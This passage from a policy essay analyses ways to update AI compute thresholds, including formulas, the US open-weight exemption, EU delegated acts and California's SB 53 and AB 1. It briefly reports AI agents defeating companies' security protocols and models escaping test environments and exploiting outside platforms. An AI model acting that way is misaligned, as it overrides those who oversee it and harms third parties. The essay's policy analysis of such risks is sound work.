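The threshold is *f* × *M*, where *M* is the compute used in the largest training run to date and *f* is a fraction, such as the tenth that Kumar and Manning suggest. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If the record grew fivefold in a year, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a model just under the new threshold would have thirty times the effective compute of a model just under the old one.

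Such a formula is therefore a poor way to monitor a known dangerous capability. It is meant to focus attention on the leading developers, whose models may have dangers nobody has seen before, and to limit how many models a regulator has to review. It also gives developers some certainty, because a record can only rise. A model that is below the threshold when training starts will still be below it at the end if its size doesn't change.

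That feature becomes a weakness if developers stop doing large training runs. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^27 operations and the whole industry then moves to efficient runs of 8 × 10^25. The threshold would stay at 10^26 and cover no new models, not even the best ones. This concern is realistic, because Kaplan has disclosed that some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Counting only the largest run of the past two years would let the threshold fall again, but it would give developers somewhat less certainty.

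A top-*N* rule ranks developers by their largest training run of the year and covers a fixed number of them. If five companies' largest runs took 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0.8 × 10^26 operations, a top-three rule would set the threshold at 3 × 10^26. The regulator's caseload would stay constant, but a company couldn't know before training whether it would be covered, because that depends on its rivals' runs. The rule would also cover three companies whether one or ten were doing dangerous work, and if two of the three merged, the fourth-ranked company would be covered even though it had changed nothing. Companies would know their status in advance if the ranking used the previous year's runs.

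### Secrecy about training compute

Any formula based on the largest training runs needs figures that developers mostly keep secret, so the regulator would need legal power to demand those figures and to penalize false reporting.

If the law sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, publishing the threshold reveals the size of that run, even if the developer reported it confidentially. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact size. A regulator that rounded down to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten would turn a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 into 10^26, and rivals would learn only that the largest run was between 1 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^27.

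Using the median of the five largest developers' biggest runs would be even better. If those runs took 13, 5, 4, 3 and 2 × 10^26 operations, the median would be 4 × 10^26, and a threshold set at a quarter of it would be 10^26. The published threshold would no longer reveal the size of the leader's run, and the leader couldn't raise it by overstating that run. Under a rule based on the single largest run, the leader could overstate one figure and exempt its own mid-sized models along with everyone else's. Auditors would then have to check for overstatement as well as understatement, which developers usually have more reason to attempt.

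### The best open-weight model

The United States wrote another kind of moving line into its AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of AI chips and models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send abroad the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted published weights, since anyone can download those, and reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one available for free. The resulting threshold was:

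*T*ₜ = the larger of 10^26 and *N*ₜ

*N* is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods need to match the best open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. To give exporters certainty, the text adds that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the threshold could rise but not fall.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the best published methods could match it with half as many. The threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26, so a closed model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 no longer needs a license. If better methods later reduce the operations needed to match the open-weight model to 2.5 × 10^25, the threshold stays at 1.5 × 10^26.

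The Bureau's introduction describes an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compares training operations instead of capability. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 might be matched a year later by an open model trained with 3 × 10^25. Read literally, the text would set *N* to at most 3 × 10^25, so the threshold would stay at 10^26 and the closed model would still need a license, although anyone could download an equally capable one. The exemption would have worked only if open models caught up by using more compute rather than better methods. Comparing capability would fix this, but companies would not know whether a model was covered until they had trained and tested it.

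Developers could raise the threshold by publishing a large model, but this would be expensive and would also free rival companies' closed models from the licensing rule. A release by a foreign laboratory would raise the threshold too. Developers could push up *N* more cheaply by tuning an open model to the chosen benchmarks. The rule left the judgement to government. An exporter could rely on guidance from the Bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

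The rule was stricter than the EU's about distillation. When more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. Under this rule, the small distilled model in the earlier example would total about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, forty times its EU total. This makes it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by distilling a larger closed model.

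(The document contradicts itself on how much further training an open model could receive before it lost its exemption. The introduction allows 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever is higher, while the binding text allows 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%.)

Nobody learned how the formula would work in practice. When the Bureau issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26, so the exemption had no effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the Bureau announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control on model weights, along with most of the rest of the earlier rule, on 19 November 2026.

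The exemption resembles the old limit on computer exports, which officials raised when faster machines became widely available. Both are sensible ways to avoid controls that achieve nothing, but they are poor ways to decide which models need safety testing, because a dangerous open-weight model would loosen the rule for closed models without making any of them safer.

### How the formulas compare

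| Formula | Is the input public? | Can developers influence it? | Does a firm know before training? | If the trend reverses | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | Yes | No | The threshold, yes; the cost of its run, roughly | Deflation lowers the line slightly | Constant purchasing power |
| Compute price | Partly | Slightly, through posted rents | Yes, if the law fixes the price date | Dollar figure rises, operations don't change | Constant number of operations |
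| Scheduled cut | Yes | No | Yes | Line keeps falling | Constant capability |
| Effective compute | No | Yes, through its own estimates | Roughly | Line stops tightening | Constant capability |
| Fraction of largest run | No | Yes, especially the leader | Yes, if it starts below the line | Line stays at the old record | Covering the leaders |
| Top *N* | No | Yes | Only if based on past runs | Number covered stays the same | Constant caseload |
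| Best open-weight model | Partly | Yes, by publishing models | Yes, if it starts below the line | Line never falls | Avoiding pointless controls |

No formula that holds capability constant uses an input that is both public and measured. A scheduled cut uses a public rate that the legislature guesses in advance, while effective compute relies on a measurement that only the developer can make. The scheduled cut is better for an ordinary law because everyone can see when the rate is wrong and the legislature can correct it.

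### Caps, notice periods and floors

Safeguards can limit the damage from a wrong rate or a false report. For a threshold that is supposed to fall, a legislature could set a maximum yearly cut, *c*, and a floor, *F*:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = the largest of *T*ₜ / *c*, *F* and the formula's own result

Take a formula that calls for a sixfold cut each year, with *c* at 3 and a floor of 10^25 FLOP.

| Year | Formula alone | With cap and floor | Capability just under the line, if methods improve 6× a year |
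|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 22 |

With no adjustment, capability would rise 216-fold in the same three years. The cap makes the threshold somewhat less accurate when the formula is right, but it prevents most of the harm when the formula is badly wrong. Once the threshold reaches the floor, it erodes like any other fixed threshold, so a floor mainly sets a deadline for the legislature to revisit the rule.

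A threshold that rises with the largest training run needs both a cap on its yearly increase and a ceiling. If the threshold could at most double each year, a fivefold jump in the largest reported run, whether real or misreported, would raise it only from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. With a ceiling of, say, 10^27, the rule would always cover runs above that size, however large the leaders' runs became.

Notice periods protect developers who are planning months-long training runs. For example, a new threshold might apply only to training that starts at least six months after the regulator publishes it. At the central rate, capability at a given amount of compute rises 2.4-fold in six months, so the formula should calculate the threshold for the date it takes effect, not the date it is published. Notice also gives developers time to start a run early and keep extending it under the old rule. The law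 can prevent this by applying the new threshold to any model whose training continues past a set date.

A floor under a compute threshold protects small developers less well than it appears to, because cheaper computation would gradually bring start-ups over the threshold even after it stopped falling. A threshold based on company revenue protects them more reliably. SB 1047's consumer-price formula would be useful for adjusting that threshold, because revenue, unlike computation, tends to rise with inflation.

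## Updates by regulators and legislatures

Most AI laws have no formula for updating their thresholds, so officials or legislators have to change them. They can consider evidence that a formula would leave out, but if they do nothing, the threshold keeps eroding. The European Commission has had the power to change the EU's 10^25 FLOP line since 2024 and had not changed it by December 2026. California can change its 10^26 line only by passing another law. On 7 December 2026, fourteen months after the state adopted that line, lawmakers introduced a bill that would lower it to 10^25.

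### The European Commission's two powers

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, quoted in Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it drafts and adopts itself. It must first consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes the draft for four weeks of comment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can block the new thresholds but not amend them. They have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

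A change can therefore take effect four to seven months after the draft appears. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, capability just under the threshold rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in that time. This is quick for legislation, but the Commission has to start the process. The 10^25 figure was still in force two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act, long enough for capability just under it to rise almost ninetyfold at the same rate. Outsiders might not see the Commission preparing a change, because a proposed figure normally becomes public only with the draft.

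The Commission has done more about how to count operations, which it settled in its 2025 guidelines without needing Parliament's consent. Counting rules can change which models are covered as much as a new threshold can. In the earlier distillation example, counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data raised the small model's total almost eightfold.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission move the threshold in either direction. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should track the compute used to train those models. Grok 4, the largest training run in the public data, used about fifty times the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could defend a large increase. The disclosure by Anthropic's Kaplan weakens that case, since some frontier models used less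 than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The Commission could equally cite the article's reference to algorithmic improvements to justify lowering the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, so officials can correct errors in either direction one model at a time.

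Designation works better than a threshold for a model that is cheap to train but capable, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover hundreds of harmless models. But officials have to notice the model first, often after its release, and the developer can't predict their decision before training. Designation also works poorly when the capability comes from several models working together. Fenwick & West describe an experiment in which a combination of six openly accessible models outscored GPT-4o on a test of chatbot answers. Every model in such a combination could fall below the threshold, and none of their developers would have built the whole system.

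The EU can get better evidence than California for updating its threshold. Providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models below the systemic-risk line, must document their training compute and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request, even if the model is far below 10^25. Officials can therefore find out how much compute was used to train capable models just under the line, which they need to know before lowering it. California's SB 53 imposes no requirements on a developer that has never crossed 10^26, so the state must rely on outside estimates or voluntary disclosures such as Kaplan's.

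### How California gave up the power to revise by rule

California considered giving officials a power like the Commission's, but each successive design gave them less.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went furthest. Amendments described by the California State Assembly would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. A later version, published by the California Legislature, gave the task to the Government Operations Agency, which would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, subject to approval by a Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have considered how much compute went into models that had proved likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. If it missed the deadline, the 10^26 figure would have stayed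 in force.

That design ties the threshold to evidence of danger, but the evidence might arrive late, because an agency that waits for it learns little about a new capability until someone has trained a model that has it.

A July 2025 version of SB 53 moved the power to define a "large developer" to the state's Attorney General, who could have updated the definition by rule, according to the California State Assembly. The enacted law removed that power. From 2027, the Department of Technology instead advises legislators each year on whether to redefine the law's scope, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's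 purposes. If Congress adopted a 10^25 threshold, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number.

These instructions favour counting operations over testing capability, because a developer can estimate compute before training but gets test results only afterwards. The instructions also make it awkward to recommend a threshold based on the industry's largest run, since outsiders can't verify the size of that run.

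The California Legislature expected the threshold in SB 53 to become outdated. It wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Legislature kept the power to make such changes itself, so a recommendation has no effect until both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it. A recommendation made on 1 January 2027 could lead to a law signed that autumn and in force on 1 January 2028. An urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, can take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

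### The first attempt to lower the California line

California began to reconsider its law before the first annual recommendation was due. In September 2026, after a series of safety incidents, Newsom ordered a review. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Four outside experts advised on the review, and the Government Operations Agency published its report on 18 November.

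According to the Governor of California, the report calls for the state, not the companies, to set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this means the standards would have no size threshold, and even the smallest start-up would have to meet them. The report also recommends compulsory independent testing, a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

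Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's model threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). *RTFB* also describes the bill as carrying out the November recommendations and going further in places. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that some duties would apply to every frontier developer, and the strongest only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Those large developers would have to let evaluators assigned by the state work inside the company.

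| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line for a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Test for a large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year in frontier research spending |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Time to report if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Independent oversight | None | State-assigned evaluators, for large developers |

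A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably cover the Claude models that SB 53 misses. By the earlier estimates, though, some of them may have taken only about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. At the central rate of progress, better methods would allow developers to train equally capable models below the threshold in about five months.

SB 53 also has gaps unrelated to its compute threshold. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including an attack involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, met the law's definition of a reportable incident. Much of what the public knows about them comes from voluntary reports. Lowering the compute threshold would not have changed that, so AB 1 also widens the definition.

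AB 1's spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories that have no revenue and so escape SB 53's heavier duties. Its threshold is low compared with other proposals. The federal FRONTIER Act would require $1 billion in spending over three years, more than three times as much per year, plus $50 million in revenue. A developer below AB 1's spending threshold could still train fairly large models. At October 2026 rental prices, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the bill's compute threshold, though salaries and experiments would use up part of that budget.

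The move from executive order to bill took about three months, but the remaining steps may take longer. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

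The delay affects how much of the drift a tenfold cut in the threshold can offset. The table compares capability just under the threshold on 1 January 2028, when an ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect, with capability just under it in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Line left at 10^26 | Line lowered to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 times as high | Half as high |
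| 6× | 57 times | 6 times |
| 20× | About 860 times | About 86 times |

At the low rate, AB 1 would make the rule stricter than SB 53 originally was. At the central rate, it would take effect about a year too late to restore the original level. An urgency statute in force by April 2027 would come much closer, with capability just under the threshold at about 1.5 times its 2025 level.

### Whether to raise the line or lower it

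Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thinks no adjustment can keep a compute threshold effective for long. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry, so lawmakers have to raise it to protect start-ups. But developers also come to need less compute for the same capabilities, so the ones that worried lawmakers soon appear in models far below the raised threshold. His example is GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

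His claim is consistent with compute estimates. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with its smallest Llama 3.1 model, takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, nearly thirty times as many. That implies an efficiency gain of about 9× a year, within the range of the research estimates, though the true gain was probably smaller because benchmarks tend to overstate small models' abilities. Still, AB 1's lower threshold would be more than ten times too high to cover such a model, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of others.

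Heim and Koessler, who treat the threshold as a first filter, would answer that it does not have to capture the same capability forever, because regulators can revise it as they learn. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes how this could work. A government sets the threshold above the compute of current models and below that of the next generation, then tests every model that crosses it. If the new generation is safe, the government raises the threshold again, and if not, it restricts the models that failed. Without any filter, regulators would have to test every new model, which would cost start-ups far more than a threshold does.

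This procedure answers Ball's objection for new dangers but not for old ones. Once a leading model has shown a dangerous capability, raising the threshold for the next generation does not cover the smaller models that acquire the same capability a year or two later. The Transformer article deliberately leaves that problem aside. The procedure also assumes that each new generation will use more compute. Kaplan's disclosure shows that it need not. A regulator could therefore set the threshold above the current generation and miss the next one entirely.

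Ball's other argument concerns decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over many data centres. Splitting a run does not reduce the operations counted toward a legal threshold, but it makes an unreported run harder to detect. The reply in Transformer is that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie about it to the government. This is persuasive for a run of 10^26 operations, which costs $192 million at October 2026 rents. It is less persuasive at 10^25, where a run costs $19 million, so lowering a threshold makes enforcement harder and extends it to more runs. The reply will get weaker as prices fall.

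Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same efficiency gains and has recommended a 10^25 threshold for large developers since June 2026. Its policy proposals that month would also let governments block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development.

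As a law's duties get heavier, it matters more which companies its thresholds cover. A small company covered by mistake can tolerate having to publish a report, but having to host a state evaluator could ruin it. A legislature that adds duties to a law should therefore reconsider both the dollar and compute thresholds at the same time, as AB 1 does.

David Sacks objects to the 10^25 threshold partly because of such burdens. According to EconoTimes, he argues that a low threshold helps established companies because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $1 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $1 billion training budget, but 5% of the cost of a single run at 10^25 operations. If the cost of such a run fell to $5 million by the end of 2030, as in the central projection,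 compliance would add 20%.

But few small firms train at that scale now. Of the roughly nine developers counted earlier above 10^25 operations, only Mistral comes close to being small. Public counts may miss the lesser-known developers Sacks has in mind, but his objection applies more to 2030 than to 2027.

Combining a lower compute threshold with a company-size test answers most of the objection. Under AB 1, a start-up that spent $40 million a year and trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have only the duties that apply to all frontier developers, and would not have to host an evaluator. Sacks could reply that even the basic duties have a fixed cost, and that the legislature can add to them later. A stricter size test would address that concern by exempting small developers completely, but the state would get no reports from a start-up with a dangerous model. Basic incident reporting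 seems worth its cost for a company that can afford a $19 million training run, but is harder to justify for one that paid $5 million.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the bill would favour large laboratories, because its meaningful restrictions apply only to them. He also cites support from some of their staff, including two OpenAI employees who welcome both AB 1 and a stricter companion bill, and a Google DeepMind researcher who calls the bills urgent. These employees do not speak for their companies, which may still lobby for changes.

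The case for lowering the compute threshold is stronger than the case for raising it, as long as a separate test of company size protects small firms. The main argument for raising it is that small firms need protection, which a company-size test provides more directly. Regulators would still have a reason to raise the threshold if testing showed that models trained with close to 10^25 operations were harmless. The incidents behind California's review, in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms, are evidence against raising it, although they do not by themselves show how large a model has to be to be dangerous.

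### Officials compared with formulas

Officials differ greatly in how fast they can act. AB 1's stricter companion, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust those caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The same arrangement could work for a coverage threshold, though these caps are not one. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would similarly let a commission replace the 10^26 figure by regulation.

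| Route | Who decides | Time for one change | Rise in capability meanwhile, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 4 to 7 months from the draft | 1.8 to 2.8× |
| SB 1047 | Agency, with a board's approval | Yearly | 6× |
| SB 53 | Department advises; Legislature and governor decide | About a year from the advice | 6× |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (for its caps) | Emergency services office | Quarterly | 1.6× |
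| Scheduled cut | Legislature, once | None needed | None, if the rate is right |

An agency that updates a threshold late but accurately can limit erosion better than a statute that lowers it on a fixed schedule that is too slow. Suppose that training methods improve sixfold a year and an agency cuts the threshold every January by the previous year's measured progress. The capability attainable just under the threshold rises sixfold during the year and then returns to its original level, so it never exceeds six times that level. If a statute instead halves the threshold every year, that capability triples annually and passes six times its original level after about twenty months. The agency's advantage depends on regular reviews, because skipping even one lets capability reach 36 times the original level. Officials can go decades without a review, as the US Treasury has with the cash-reporting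 threshold it has left unchanged since 1972.

What happens by default when nobody acts may matter more than who makes the decision. In the EU, in SB 53 and in SB 1047's fallback clause, the old number stays in force until someone changes it, so anyone who benefits from the drift only has to cause delay. A scheduled cut takes effect unless someone intervenes, so its opponents have to argue for a change.

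Officials have a clear advantage over formulas and scheduled cuts when the evidence changes. After Anthropic's disclosure, one outside observer cut his estimate of the compute behind its Opus 4 models by a factor of four. Officials could account for such a correction at their next review. A formula based on the largest known run would not reflect it, and a scheduled cut would continue at the rate legislators had guessed years earlier. Officials can also recognise that defences have improved and leave the threshold unchanged. But they can misread evidence too, as US officials did when they raised the limit on computer exports in 2002.

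*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma between acting too early, which can entrench ineffective policies, and waiting while the danger grows. SB 53 addresses this by requiring developers to produce evidence for later laws. This is sensible for a new technology, provided those developers include the ones with the most capable models.

Formulas usually give developers more certainty, because a published schedule lets them calculate the threshold for a training run they plan to start in two years. Statutes give almost as much, since companies can follow a bill for months before it takes effect. Agency rules give less warning. If an agency revised its threshold every quarter, the threshold could change during a five-month training run. A notice period would avoid this but slow the agency's response.

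Companies can lobby over a formula once, while the legislature is writing it, but they can lobby over a discretionary threshold at every review. Before SB 53 passed, legislators met opponents' concerns by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. A year later, after the incidents of 2026 had shifted the politics, AB 1 proposed a $100 million threshold based on spending rather than revenue, and stronger oversight than the audits would have provided. Neither bill's threshold was based on measurements of prices or algorithms.
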